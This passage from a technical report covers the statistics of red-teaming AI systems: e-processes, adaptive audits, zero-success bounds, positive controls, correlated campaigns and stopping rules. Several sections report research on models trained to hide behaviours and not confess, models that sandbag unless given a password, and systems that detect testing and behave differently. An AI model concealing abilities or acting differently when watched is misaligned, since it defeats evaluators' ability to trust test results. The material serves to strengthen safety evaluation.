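1. Take as the hypothesis that each campaign has at least a 10% chance of success. The developer hopes to reject it.
2. Choose a rate to bet on, here 2%, before the campaigns start.
3. Begin with evidence of 1. After each clean campaign, multiply it by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.089. After each successful attack, multiply it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2.
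4. Pass the system if the evidence reaches 20.

Each multiplier is the ratio of an outcome's probabilities at the two rates. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, so the bet is fair. At any higher rate, the developer loses on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the evidence *ever* reaching 1/α is at most α. For a 5% false pass rate, 1/α is 20.

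Ten clean campaigns bring the evidence to 2.3. A success in the eleventh would cut it to 0.47, and making up for one success takes about 19 clean campaigns. With no successes, the evidence reaches 19.7 after 35 campaigns and exceeds 20 at the 36th. With one success anywhere in the first 36 campaigns, the system passes at the 56th.

The e-process needs seven more clean campaigns than the 29 a fixed design needs. The developer could avoid the extra seven by betting on a rate of zero. Each clean campaign would then multiply the evidence by 1/0.90, and the 29th would take it past 20. But a single success would reduce the evidence to zero for good, whereas the original bet allows it to recover.

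The threshold of 20 also covers testing that continues forever, so it is stricter than necessary for a test that has to end. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyses this excess strictness. In the example, if the developer runs at most 60 campaigns and stops and fails the system at the second success, the false pass rate is 3.3%. The table compares this version with the earlier plans, assuming that the two-stage plan also fails a system at the second success.

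| | 30 campaigns, no successes allowed | 46 campaigns, one allowed | Two stages of 30 | E-process, at most 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes if the true rate is 1% | 74.0% | 92.2% | 90.6% | 90.4% |
| Passes if it is 2% | 54.5% | 76.5% | 72.8% | 72.0% |
| Passes if it is 5% | 21.5% | 32.3% | 28.7% | 26.5% |
| Passes if it is 10% | 4.2% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Average campaigns if the true rate is 1% | 30 | 46 | 37 | 40 |

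If the developer can commit to 60 campaigns and two decision points, the two-stage plan is slightly cheaper and no harder to run. The e-process is more useful when nobody knows how many campaigns the budget will cover. It also lets someone else continue the testing. If a developer stops with evidence of 8 and an outside evaluator runs a new batch of campaigns with evidence of 3, the combined evidence is 8 × 3 = 24, which is enough to pass. This works only if the evaluator chose its bets before seeing its own results and nobody left out an unfavourable batch.

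A developer may prefer a running upper bound to a verdict. A *confidence sequence* provides one through a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true rate. The developer runs an e-process against every candidate rate and discards each rate once the evidence against it reaches 20. With the same 2% bet, 60 clean campaigns give an upper bound of 6.8%, compared with 4.9% from a fixed design. *CELEUS* (2026) applies such intervals to ordinary model evaluation and reaches its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer samples than rival methods. Much of that reduction comes from choosing informative samples and predicting the results of the others, and a red team may not be able to do either for attacks not yet invented.

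If an e-process fails to reach 20, that does not show that the success rate is above 10%, since a small bet gains little even when the hypothesis is badly wrong. A pass, in turn, stands regardless of later results. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent's simulated record crossed the threshold at its fourteenth mission and then continued with 340 failures in a row. The paper defends keeping the certificate, because the guarantee concerns how often an unacceptable system ever crosses the threshold. Deploying that agent would still be unreasonable, so a developer that keeps testing after a pass should report the later results as well.

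Separate claims about several kinds of misuse require more trials. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, calculates that under simple conditions the number of trials grows roughly in proportion to the number of categories that need their own guarantee. With five categories, five separate e-processes would take 180 clean campaigns, compared with 36 for one pooled claim. Those 180 campaigns are enough if the developer will release the system only when all five categories pass. If the developer wants to announce each pass separately and keep the chance of any false pass below 5%, a standard correction raises the threshold to 100 and the total to 275 campaigns.

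### Two opposed hypotheses in an adaptive audit

An e-process allows any stopping rule, but the example above also assumed that every campaign has the same chance of success. Red teams learn, so their later campaigns may be much more dangerous than their first. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) studies audits in which the auditor chooses each test case based on earlier results and may stop at any time.

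Because a failure settles more than a clean result does, they set up two opposed null hypotheses and collect evidence against each.

The *model's null* is that the system has no failure mode, meaning a subgroup of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of the population and on which the system's average score is below a threshold q. Rejecting this null means the system has failed. The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's strategy will find failure modes within a budget of m observations and keep selecting them from then on. Rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit.

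At most one of the two hypotheses can be true, so the auditor can run an e-process against each at the 5% level without correcting for running two tests. The first e-process to reach 20 determines the outcome.

However, the two processes can't start together. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can meaningfully declare a pass before observation m. One auditor might never settle on a failure mode, so the system ought to pass. A second might choose exactly the same subgroups until observation m, then find a failure mode and stay with it. Before that point, the two audits produce results with the same probabilities, so any procedure must declare a pass that early equally often in both. A pass would be an error in the second audit, so the procedure may declare one at most 5% of the time. The same limit therefore applies to the first audit, which is no better than ignoring the data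 and passing one system in 20 at random.

In the earlier example, 36 clean campaigns were enough because every campaign was assumed to have the same chance of success, which makes the first 36 informative about the next 36. They are not informative if the attackers may be about to discover something. A developer whose team learns as it goes could follow Zhou and colleagues by choosing a budget, say 20 campaigns, and starting to count evidence for a pass only with the twentieth. With the same 2% bet, the earliest possible pass would then come at campaign 55, though a failure could still come at any time.

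They recommend a larger budget for higher-risk uses or rarer failures. For a consumer product, they suggest the number of cases a typical user might try. A red team could use the number of campaigns a determined attacker could run, though this is harder to estimate.

#### What the experiments found

The first experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated answers. Zhou and colleagues gave the imaginary system high accuracy in biology and physics and, in three of the four versions, lower accuracy in chemistry. The threshold was 85%. In the worst version the system answered 25% to 40% of chemistry questions correctly, depending on their level, and in the mildest it answered 60% to 77%. The researchers ran each audit 100 times with a budget of 40 observations and a maximum of 250.

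Auditors that learned from earlier answers found the weakness far more often than those that followed a sampling plan fixed in advance. The best method updated its bet on the failure rate as results arrived. It also split its stake across bets with different starting points, in case the auditor needed time to learn where to look. An auditor told where the weakness was could reject the system after only 15 to 25 observations.

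The less capable auditors not only missed the weakness but frequently passed the flawed system. Zhou and colleagues point out that these passes were mathematically correct, because the auditor's null was false. The audit established only that the auditor's strategy was not going to find the failure, so a reader who took "passed" to mean "robust" would have been wrong. When the system had no weakness, every method passed it at a high rate, but the better auditors needed considerably more observations, so a quick pass can be a sign of a weak auditor.

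The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked 81 notes in 28 categories. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category and fell below the 83% threshold in 11 of the 28. The same method again did best among those given no prior knowledge of the weak categories. Its auditor learned from the text alone to sample those categories more often, and the correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84.

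#### Applying the method to red-teaming

Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass can certify the whole system, but only as the budget grows without limit and only if the auditor is certain to converge on a failure mode whenever one exists. Nobody can promise that a human red team will do so. Zhou and colleagues used only programs as auditors in their experiments and left teams of people and AI agents to future work. A developer can at least test its attackers on a system with a known weakness before relying on a pass.

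The definition of a failure mode is a bigger obstacle because it excludes small subgroups. Both experiments set the minimum subgroup at 5% of the population, and the planted or known weaknesses were much larger. Chemistry made up 42% of the GPQA questions, and the categories below the threshold made up 39% of the clinical comparisons. A jailbreak may depend on wording that almost no ordinary user would type, so it can work every time and still fall outside any subgroup large enough to count.

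A developer could define the population as campaigns by capable attackers instead of ordinary inputs. The claim would then cover a method used in 5% of those campaigns, but not rarer methods. If one campaign in 200 uses a method that always works, there is a 74% chance that none of 60 campaigns will use it, and the method will stop being rare once somebody publishes it.

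## What a stage with no successful attack supports

Twenty campaigns against the final version of developer B's system produced no successful attack. Suppose developer B had planned exactly 20 campaigns, had run them all against one unchanged system and would have reported the results whatever they were. Suppose also that the campaigns were independent and equally likely to succeed. Developer B didn't plan its test that way, but this favourable case gives the most that 20 campaigns without a successful attack could support.

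### The upper bound after zero successes

If each campaign succeeds with probability p, all n campaigns fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 campaigns the bound is 13.9%.

Doctors use a shortcut called the *rule of three*, which puts the bound at 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons who read about an operation with no recorded complications. They give it for samples of more than 30. In smaller samples, the bound it gives is slightly too high.

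| Clean campaigns | 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Attackers' time at 20 hours per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 400 hours |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 600 hours |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 1,200 hours |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1% | 5,980 hours |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | 0.1% | 59,900 hours |

To support a claim of "below 1%", ten attackers would have to work 40-hour weeks for 15 weeks without success. A plan that allows one success needs 473 campaigns, or 9,460 hours. Few developers will spend that much expert time on one version of a system, so they usually won't be able to support a claim that the success rate per campaign is below a few per cent.

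Some reports give the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval instead, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side. For 20 clean campaigns the upper end is 16.8%, so a report should state which kind of bound it uses.

The bound is a pessimistic limit, so treating it as an estimate is a mistake. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining bounds compounds the pessimism. Suppose an attacker has to defeat two safeguards, and 20 campaigns against each one fail. The 95% upper bound on each success rate is 13.9%, and multiplying the two gives a bound of 1.9% on the chance of defeating both. But if both rates were 13.9%, the chance of all 40 campaigns failing would be only 1 in 400, so the 1.9% bound is far more cautious than a 95% label suggests. A joint calculation from all 40 campaigns gives a bound of 0.5%, if success against one safeguard doesn't make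 success against the other more likely.

Someone who needs an estimate has to bring in other information. After 20 campaigns with no successful attack, two standard "neutral" starting assumptions in Bayesian statistics give average success rates of 4.5% and 2.4%. The first is nearly twice the second, though both assumptions are meant to favour no particular result. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends starting from what is already known and using the full range of uncertainty afterwards. For a red team, the starting point might be how often similar campaigns succeeded against earlier versions. The developer has an interest in choosing a favourable starting point, so it should publish its choice alongside the plain bound.

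### How far a clean result should shift belief

In the security company's preprint, Kaur uses likelihood ratios to approach the problem. Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary and traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, which is also the source of the rule of three. The preprint's harm rates are assumptions, because few developers have published measured ones. Its results are best read as estimates of how much testing would be needed if the assumed rates were correct.

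Kaur compares an unacceptable harm rate, pᵤ, with an acceptable one, pₛ, usually half as large, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. A clean result on n independent prompts is

[(1 − pₛ) / (1 − pᵤ)]ⁿ

times more probable at the acceptable rate. For small rates this is close to e raised to the power n(pᵤ − pₛ), so the weight of a clean result depends on the number of prompts multiplied by the difference between the rates. With the number of prompts fixed, the ratio approaches 1 as both rates shrink. This is why 520 clean prompts favoured 0.5% over 1% by a factor of nearly 14, but favoured 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

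The required ratio depends on the decision. Under Kaur's rule, it must be at least the initial odds that the system is unsafe, multiplied by how many times worse an unsafe release would be than an unnecessary delay. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds, needs a ratio of at least 100.

This leads to Kaur's table of claims, which gives the number of independent clean prompts that each claim requires:

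| Claim | Unacceptable rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is below a 95% upper bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds shift towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| The chance of a false pass is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
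| The odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Any number of prompts gives some upper bound, though not necessarily a useful one. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for every claim in the 1% column and the first two in the 0.1% column. For the other columns, it is enough only for an upper bound.

#### The rate below which clean results cannot certify safety

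Kaur proves two theorems about a developer with a limit on how many prompts it can test. Above a certain harm rate, some affordable number of clean prompts shifts the odds by the required factor. Below it, no affordable number does, however varied the prompts. If the required factor is F and the limit is N prompts, the dividing rate is about

2 ln F / N

when the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one. With a limit of 100,000 prompts and a factor of 2, it is about one in 72,000. For a factor of 100, it rises to about one in 11,000.

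Changing the acceptable rate makes little difference. Even if the alternative is a perfectly safe system, the dividing rate only falls by about half. Rescoring the same results can't help, because it adds no information about the system. A more sensitive judge could help, because it would detect harms that the old judge missed and so raise the rate at which they show up in the test.

Kaur does not claim that any category of catastrophic misuse falls below the threshold, because nobody has good measurements of those rates. But a developer that suspects its category falls below it should look for another kind of evidence before paying for a bigger benchmark.

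The line is much higher for campaigns because there are so few of them. With a limit of 60 campaigns and a factor of 2, it is about 2.3%. Sixty campaigns with no successful attack are only 1.8 times as probable at a success rate of 1% as at 2%, so 1,200 hours of work yield only weak evidence for the lower rate.

#### When one success carries as much evidence as none

Kaur also calculates the harm rate at which a clean result and a single observed harm shift the odds equally far in opposite directions. When the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, this happens at an unacceptable rate of about 0.69/n for n prompts, or 0.13% for 520 prompts. A single harm is stronger evidence than a clean result only when the unacceptable rate is below this value.

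At about twice the crossing rate, or 0.27%, a single harm is not evidence for either hypothesis. Above that rate, it is evidence for the safer one, as in the earlier comparison of 1% with 0.5%. The same applies to campaigns. If the question is whether 10% or 5% of them succeed, one success in 60 is 12 times more probable at 5% than at 10%, and no successes in 60 is 26 times more probable.

The developer must still repair any weakness that the success exposed.

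### Telling a weak system from a strong one

The same arithmetic works without a fixed list of prompts. For a skilled attacker's campaign, it uses the chances of success against a weak system and an acceptable one (90% and 10% in Kaur's example) instead of the two harm rates. The difference between these chances determines how much evidence a campaign with no successful attack provides that the system is acceptable.

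| Chance of success against a weak system | Chance against an acceptable system | How many times more probable one clean campaign is from the acceptable system | The same for five clean campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | about 59,000 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 5% | 1.9 | 25 |

All three pairs are invented, and the first two are Kaur's illustrations. The attackers in the first two rows have the same 90% success rate against a weak system, but five campaigns without a successful attack by those in the second row provide weaker evidence than one such campaign by those in the first. The attackers in the last row succeed far less often than those in the second but provide better evidence.

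A team that counted trivial outputs as successes could end up with rates of 90% and 85%. It would "break" almost every system, which might look impressive in a report. If it then failed to break one, the most likely explanation would be bad luck.

#### Measuring the detection rate

A developer can measure the chance of success against a weak system with a *positive control*, a system known to have the weakness, which might be an old version with an unrepaired jailbreak. The attackers should get the same time and instructions as in the real test and shouldn't know which system is the control. The share of their campaigns that find the weakness estimates the detection rate. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build suitable systems but almost never report this rate.

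A few control campaigns are not enough to measure it well. If nine out of ten succeed, the estimate is 90%, but the 95% lower bound is 61%. If the true rate is 61%, and campaigns against an acceptable system succeed 10% of the time, a clean campaign is only 2.3 times as likely with an acceptable system as with an unacceptable one, rather than 9 times.

Real detection rates can be much lower than 90%. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times, with ten guesses each time. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the most useful extra tool. A clean campaign by a red team with those detection rates would provide little reassurance. Even if the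 team never succeeded against an acceptable system, a clean campaign would be only 1.6 or 2.4 times as likely with an acceptable system as with an unacceptable one.

The averages also hide large differences between weaknesses. With ordinary conversation, the investigator identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it could also read conversations from an automated auditing program, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Results also depended on the training method. The best tool found 87% of behaviours in the group of models where it did best, but gave almost no improvement in the hardest group. A developer that uses an easy control will therefore overestimate its team's chances of finding a subtle weakness, so it may need several controls.

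The control also needs checking. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested whether 13 AuditBench models showed their documented behaviours before using them. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and differ clearly from an ordinary model. Only seven of the 13 passed. If a red team finds nothing in one of the other six, there may have been little to find.

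#### Why the other rate is harder to measure

To measure how often attackers succeed against an acceptable system, a developer needs a system it already knows is acceptable, which is usually what the red-teaming was supposed to establish. If attackers break a system the developer presumed acceptable, their success may be a false alarm or may reveal a real weakness that nobody knew about.

Researchers can avoid this problem by building both kinds of model themselves. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave testers five models, two of which concealed some of their abilities during tests. The other three were benign but had odd behaviours planted to cause false alarms. Within a limit of 160 person-hours, the testers flagged one of the two concealing models and all three benign ones. On those figures, a flag was evidence that a model was benign. But with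 samples this small, one detection out of two is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 99%, and three false alarms out of three with a rate as low as 37%. Taylor and colleagues say that they cannot estimate either rate.

Kaur suggests using an upper limit when the rate at which attackers succeed against acceptable systems is unknown. Suppose a developer can justify a limit of 50%, and its attackers succeed against weak systems 90% of the time. A campaign with no successful attack is then at least 5 times as likely if the system is acceptable as it is if the system is weak.

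### Campaigns that share a cause

The calculations so far treat every campaign as independent, which is often wrong even when testers count campaigns correctly. Suppose 12 attackers run five campaigns each and all 60 fail. The bound for 60 independent campaigns is 4.9%, but each attacker brings the same skills and blind spots to all five of their campaigns.

The correction for families of similar prompts works here too, with each attacker's campaigns as a family. If the correlation between results within a family is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, which leaves about 33 effective campaigns and a bound of 8.6%. If each attacker's five campaigns always had the same result, there would be only 12 effective campaigns, and the bound would be 22.1%.

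For a formal bound, Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model, which here gives each attacker a different success rate. Its bound for this example is 6.9%. The simple correction was too cautious here, but both methods give a higher bound than the 4.9% that someone reporting carelessly would give.

Neither method can estimate the correlation from the clean stage, because the results don't vary when every campaign fails. The developer has to take the correlation from earlier stages or positive controls, or else count each attacker as one trial and accept the higher bound.

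A shared cause can distort an estimate more when testers assess the parts of a task separately. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study tests that divide a long task into milestones and start an AI agent from a prepared position at each one. Suppose the agent passes each of two milestones 10% of the time. It has a 1% chance of passing both at the first try if the results are independent, but a 10% chance if one hidden factor decides both. Separate tests of the milestones would show the same pass rates in either case. The same problem arises when a developer tests two filters separately and multiplies the results, since one method of attack might defeat both.

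### Test attacks and real attacks

A test in which every attack fails bounds the success rate only for attacks like those tested. Suppose that 60 independent campaigns fail, which gives a bound of 4.9%, but their methods represent only 95% of the campaigns real attackers would run. The other 5% might always succeed. The bound for real campaigns is then 0.95 × 4.9% + 5%, or 9.6%, and further testing with the same methods cannot bring it below 5%.

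Nobody knows the real percentage for most systems, because no large public collection of real attacks exists. Kaur would rather see the field build one than enlarge its benchmarks. Meanwhile, a developer can keep some families of attack out of its training and repairs, then test whether the safeguards resist them as well as they resist familiar attacks. Published attacks often succeed by rewording requests that models refuse in their usual form, so a model that has only learned to recognise the test prompts may fail.

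Clymer and colleagues list some evidence that a red team is a fair substitute for real attackers. In their example, the developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them large sums for success and gives them no shares in the company. Apart from the routine repairs that continue after release, the developer doesn't train the safeguards on the team's queries, so that they don't become unusually good at stopping this team. Where a harm has too many routes to represent fairly, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing requests that the system should be especially easy to trick into answering. If the attackers fail at those, they would probably fail at the rest.

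Real attackers may also keep progress that the test took away. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a published record in which an agent failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They calculated how many tries the agent could have while the record still supported, with 97.5% confidence, a completion chance of at most 1%. The limit is 185 tries at individual milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and ten if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed. Both limits assume that the agent does no better from positions it reaches on its own than from the prepared ones, an assumption the test did not check.

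#### Forecasting beyond the size of the test

Even when the staged attacks are realistic, a model faces far more attacks after release than during testing. If the upper bound on the success rate is 4.9%, 49 of 1,000 attackers could still succeed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

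Jones and colleagues address this by estimating each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, instead of recording only success or failure. A query that the model refuses once might still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 repetitions. A developer can estimate that probability by sampling repeatedly or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. Jones and colleagues measure how the ten highest probabilities in the test rise with the number of queries, then extend the trend to predict the probability for the most dangerous query in a much larger set.

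They tried this on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances, using models from 2024. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the test sizes they tried for the most dangerous query, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

This avoids the need for the sample sizes in Kaur's table, which assume that each trial gives only a yes or a no, but the developer has to trust that the trend continues. The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt, so they are better suited to automated attacks than to experts who learn from each refusal.

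### A system that behaves the same when tested

All these calculations assume that the system behaves the same way in testing and in use. Clymer and colleagues state this explicitly as a claim in their safety case and support it mainly by arguing that the alternatives are implausible. In their example, nobody who might have tampered with the training data would want to help novices cause this harm, and models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. They published that judgement in May 2025, and a developer relying on it now would have to defend it again for its own model.

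Positive controls don't solve the problem. Kaur points out that if the control behaves normally during tests but the real system detects that it is being tested, the detection rate measured on the control will be higher than the rate for the real system. A clean result will then seem to be stronger evidence than it is.

Taylor and colleagues found a partial remedy for models that conceal their abilities. When they trained such a model on a single correct answer from the same kind of test, it showed its full ability. Training sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove concealment, but a developer doesn't need that proof if it only wants to measure a model's full ability. The concealing models in this study had been trained to underperform unless given a password, and the remedy may work less well on a model that conceals its abilities without having been trained to.

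Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no test that ends when a system is approved can rule out an attacker who leaves the system alone until it is approved.

### Why clean results still count

Kaur calls it an overcorrection to dismiss clean results as worthless because of these many conditions, and likelihood ratios support that view. A successful attack counts against a system only if the attack is more likely to succeed against a weak system than a strong one. The attack is then less likely to fail against the weak system, so a failure counts in the system's favour. Anyone who accepts successful attacks as evidence therefore has to accept clean results too, even if they sometimes carry very little weight.

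Clean results are strong evidence against common weaknesses. If a quarter of campaigns like developer B's could succeed, 20 planned campaigns would all fail in only about one test in 315. Twenty failures are therefore good evidence that the attacks this team can mount no longer work easily, which can help a developer decide whether to move on to more expensive testing. For harms too rare for any affordable test to detect, Kaur recommends that the developer admit that clean results cannot certify the system and name the other evidence it is relying on.

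## How the stopping rule and the order of outcomes change the claim

Suppose 29 campaigns against a system fail and the 30th succeeds. The developer hasn't changed the system, the campaigns are independent, and each has the same chance of success. The developer wants to claim that this chance is below 10%. Whether the 30 results support that claim depends partly on what the developer would have done if the campaigns had gone differently.

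### One record under two stopping rules

A *p-value* is the probability, if some hypothesis is true, of getting evidence against it at least as strong as the evidence obtained. The hypothesis here is that 10% of campaigns succeed, and a p-value below 0.05 would let the developer reject it at the usual level.

If the developer planned to run 30 campaigns, the p-value is 0.184 and the 95% upper bound is 14.9%. If it planned to stop at the first success, however long that took, the p-value is 0.047 and the bound is 9.8%. The same 30 results support the claim only under the second plan. Listing the results each plan could have produced shows why.

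| | 30 campaigns planned | Stop at the first success |
|---|---|---|
| Result obtained | One success in 30 | First success in campaign 30 |
| Results at least as favourable, with their chances at a 10% rate | No success (4.24%); one success in any of the 30 campaigns (14.13%) | First success in campaign 30 (0.47%); first success after campaign 30 (4.24%) |
| Less favourable results | Two or more successes | First success in campaigns 1 to 29 |
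| P-value | 0.184 | 0.047 |
| 95% upper bound | 14.9% | 9.8% |

The exact sequence, 29 failures and then a success, has a 0.47% chance under either plan. The plans differ in how they treat a single success that comes earlier. If 30 campaigns are planned, a single success in the third campaign is as good a result as a single success in the thirtieth. If the plan is to stop at the first success, a success in the third campaign ends the test with one success in three campaigns, which is a much worse result. The 29 earlier positions for a single success have a combined probability of 13.7%, which is the whole difference between the two p-values.

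The bound of 9.8% is the same as for 29 planned campaigns with no success. If a developer stops at the first success, that success therefore does not raise the bound on the success rate. The test was always going to end with a success, so only the number of campaigns it took is informative.

A developer with this record has an incentive to say, after the fact, that it always planned to stop at the first success. Outsiders can't check that from the results, so they should accept the lower bound only if the developer wrote down the stopping rule before testing.

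### The raw rate after an early stop

The raw success rate, successes divided by campaigns, is correct on average if the developer fixes the number of campaigns in advance. Stopping at the first success inflates it, as noted earlier, to an average of

p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p),

where p is the true rate. For a true rate of 10%, this comes to 25.6%.

One test in ten ends at the first campaign and gives a rate of 100%, and another 9% end at the second and give 50%. Long tests can't offset these overestimates, because their estimates can be at most 10 percentage points too low, while a one-campaign estimate is 90 points too high. The typical error is smaller than the average error. Half of all tests end by the seventh campaign, where the raw rate is 14.3%, and 61% give a figure above the true rate of 10%.

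Even one optional extra trial biases the raw success rate. Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, describe an experiment that ends after one trial if that trial succeeds and after two otherwise. If the true success rate is 10%, the raw rate averages 14.5%.

A developer that stops at the *r*th success, with r at least two, can correct the bias. If the *r*th success comes in campaign N, the unbiased estimate is

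(r − 1) / (N − 1).

The formula leaves out the last campaign, which had to be a success because the test would otherwise have continued. Developer A, from the first section, had successes in campaigns 9, 31 and 52. If it had planned to stop at the third success, its raw rate would have been 3/52 (5.8%) and the unbiased estimate 2/51 (3.9%). But it planned 60 campaigns, so its raw rate of 5% needs no correction.

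The correction doesn't work when a developer stops at the first success (r = 1). The only unbiased estimate is then 100% if the first campaign succeeds and 0% if it fails, regardless of later campaigns. Although this estimate is correct on average, it is useless in any particular case, so the developer should report the upper bound and which campaign succeeded, but not the raw rate.

Someone with results from many such tests can avoid the bias by dividing total successes by total campaigns. At a true rate of 10%, 100 tests that each stop at the first success will contain 100 successes in about 1,000 campaigns. The average of the 100 separate rates would still be biased.

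### Ranking the results of a staged test

A p-value is calculated from all the results at least as favourable as the one obtained, so we have to decide which results those are. This was easy in the example above, where fewer successes or a longer wait was better. It is harder in a staged test, because the results can come from different numbers of campaigns.

Under the two-stage plan described earlier, a system can pass with no successes in 30 campaigns or one success in 60. It isn't obvious which is stronger evidence of a low success rate, because the result with no successes comes from half as much testing.

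*Available Sample Space Orderings in a Sequential Test*, part of the manual for the statistics program SAS, describes three rankings that statisticians use for clinical trials. They work as follows when adapted to this plan.

*Stagewise ordering* ranks a pass at an early stage above all later results and a failure at an early stage below them. Among results from the same stage, those with fewer successes rank higher. A first stage with no successes therefore ranks above a later result of one success in 60.

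*Likelihood-ratio ordering* ranks results by how far they depart from the hypothesis, relative to the variation expected from chance. At a 10% rate, 30 campaigns produce three successes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.64, so a first stage with no successes is 1.83 standard deviations below the average. Sixty campaigns produce six on average, with a standard deviation of 2.32, so a total of one success is 2.15 standard deviations below the average and ranks higher than none in 30.

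*Estimate-based ordering* ranks outcomes by their estimated success rate. The estimate is 0% for the clean first stage and 1.7% for one success in 60, so the clean stage again ranks higher.

Suppose the test ends with one success in the first 30 campaigns and none in the next 30. If the true success rate is 10%, this result has a probability of 0.60%. Likelihood-ratio ordering ranks it as the best result the plan can produce, so the p-value includes only this probability and is 0.006. The other two orderings also include the 4.24% probability of no successes in the first stage, which raises the p-value to 0.048.

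| Ranking | P-value for one success, then a clean second stage | P-value for a clean first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Stagewise | 0.048 | 0.042 |
| Estimate-based | 0.048 | 0.042 |
| Likelihood-ratio | 0.006 | 0.048 |
| Stages ignored | 0.014 | 0.042 |

The last row treats the result as if the developer had planned 60 campaigns from the start. That calculation is wrong for this test because it includes results that could not have happened, such as 60 clean campaigns. It gives an upper bound of 7.7%, compared with 9.9% under stagewise ordering.

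#### Choosing between the rankings

Likelihood-ratio ordering gives credit for the extra testing, which is attractive when each campaign takes 20 hours of an expert's time, but the p-value can depend on a stage that never took place. The p-value for a clean first stage is 0.048 if the developer had planned a second stage of 30 campaigns, but 0.042 if it had planned ten. SAS also warns that, with some designs, a result that meets the criterion for rejecting the hypothesis can have a p-value above the significance level. The report's writers would then have to explain why the system passed despite that p-value.

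Estimate-based ordering ranks results from the lowest estimated rate to the highest, so it agrees with the figure that most readers will look at first. But it ignores the amount of testing, so it would rank no successes in 30 campaigns above one success in 600. Using it also requires knowing the planned size of every stage.

Under stagewise ordering, the p-value of a test that has ended does not depend on what was planned for later stages. This is useful for red teams, since attackers leave, release dates move and the second stage is often the part of the plan most likely to change. The ordering can also produce strange rankings. In the two-stage plan, three successes in the first 30 campaigns, which end the test, rank as worse than two in the first 30 followed by five in the next 30, although the estimated success rate is lower (10% compared with 11.7%). Both systems fail, so for a developer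 that mainly wants a verdict, the strange ranking matters less than a p-value that depends on abandoned plans.

The developer should choose a ranking before testing. If it waits, it can use stagewise ordering after a clean first stage and likelihood-ratio ordering after one success in 60, and report a p-value of 0.042 or less in both cases. At a 10% success rate, one of these two results occurs 4.8% of the time, but a valid p-value should be 0.042 or less at most 4.2% of the time. The excess is small because this plan has only two passing results. A more practical danger is that a regulator asks for a p-value below 0.01 and the developer then picks the one ranking that provides it.

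### The dispute over the likelihood principle

Many statisticians think all these calculations are wrong in principle, because they depend on results that didn't happen. The *likelihood* of a success rate is the probability of getting the observed results if that rate were the true one. According to the *likelihood principle*, the likelihoods of the possible rates contain all the evidence an experiment provides about the true rate.

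For the record with one success in campaign 30, the likelihood of a rate p is p(1 − p)²⁹ if the developer planned to stop at the first success. If it planned 30 campaigns and we look only at the total, the likelihood is 30p(1 − p)²⁹. The factor of 30 doesn't depend on p, so it cancels when we compare two rates. Under either plan, the record is 2.4 times as probable at a rate of 5% as at a rate of 10%.

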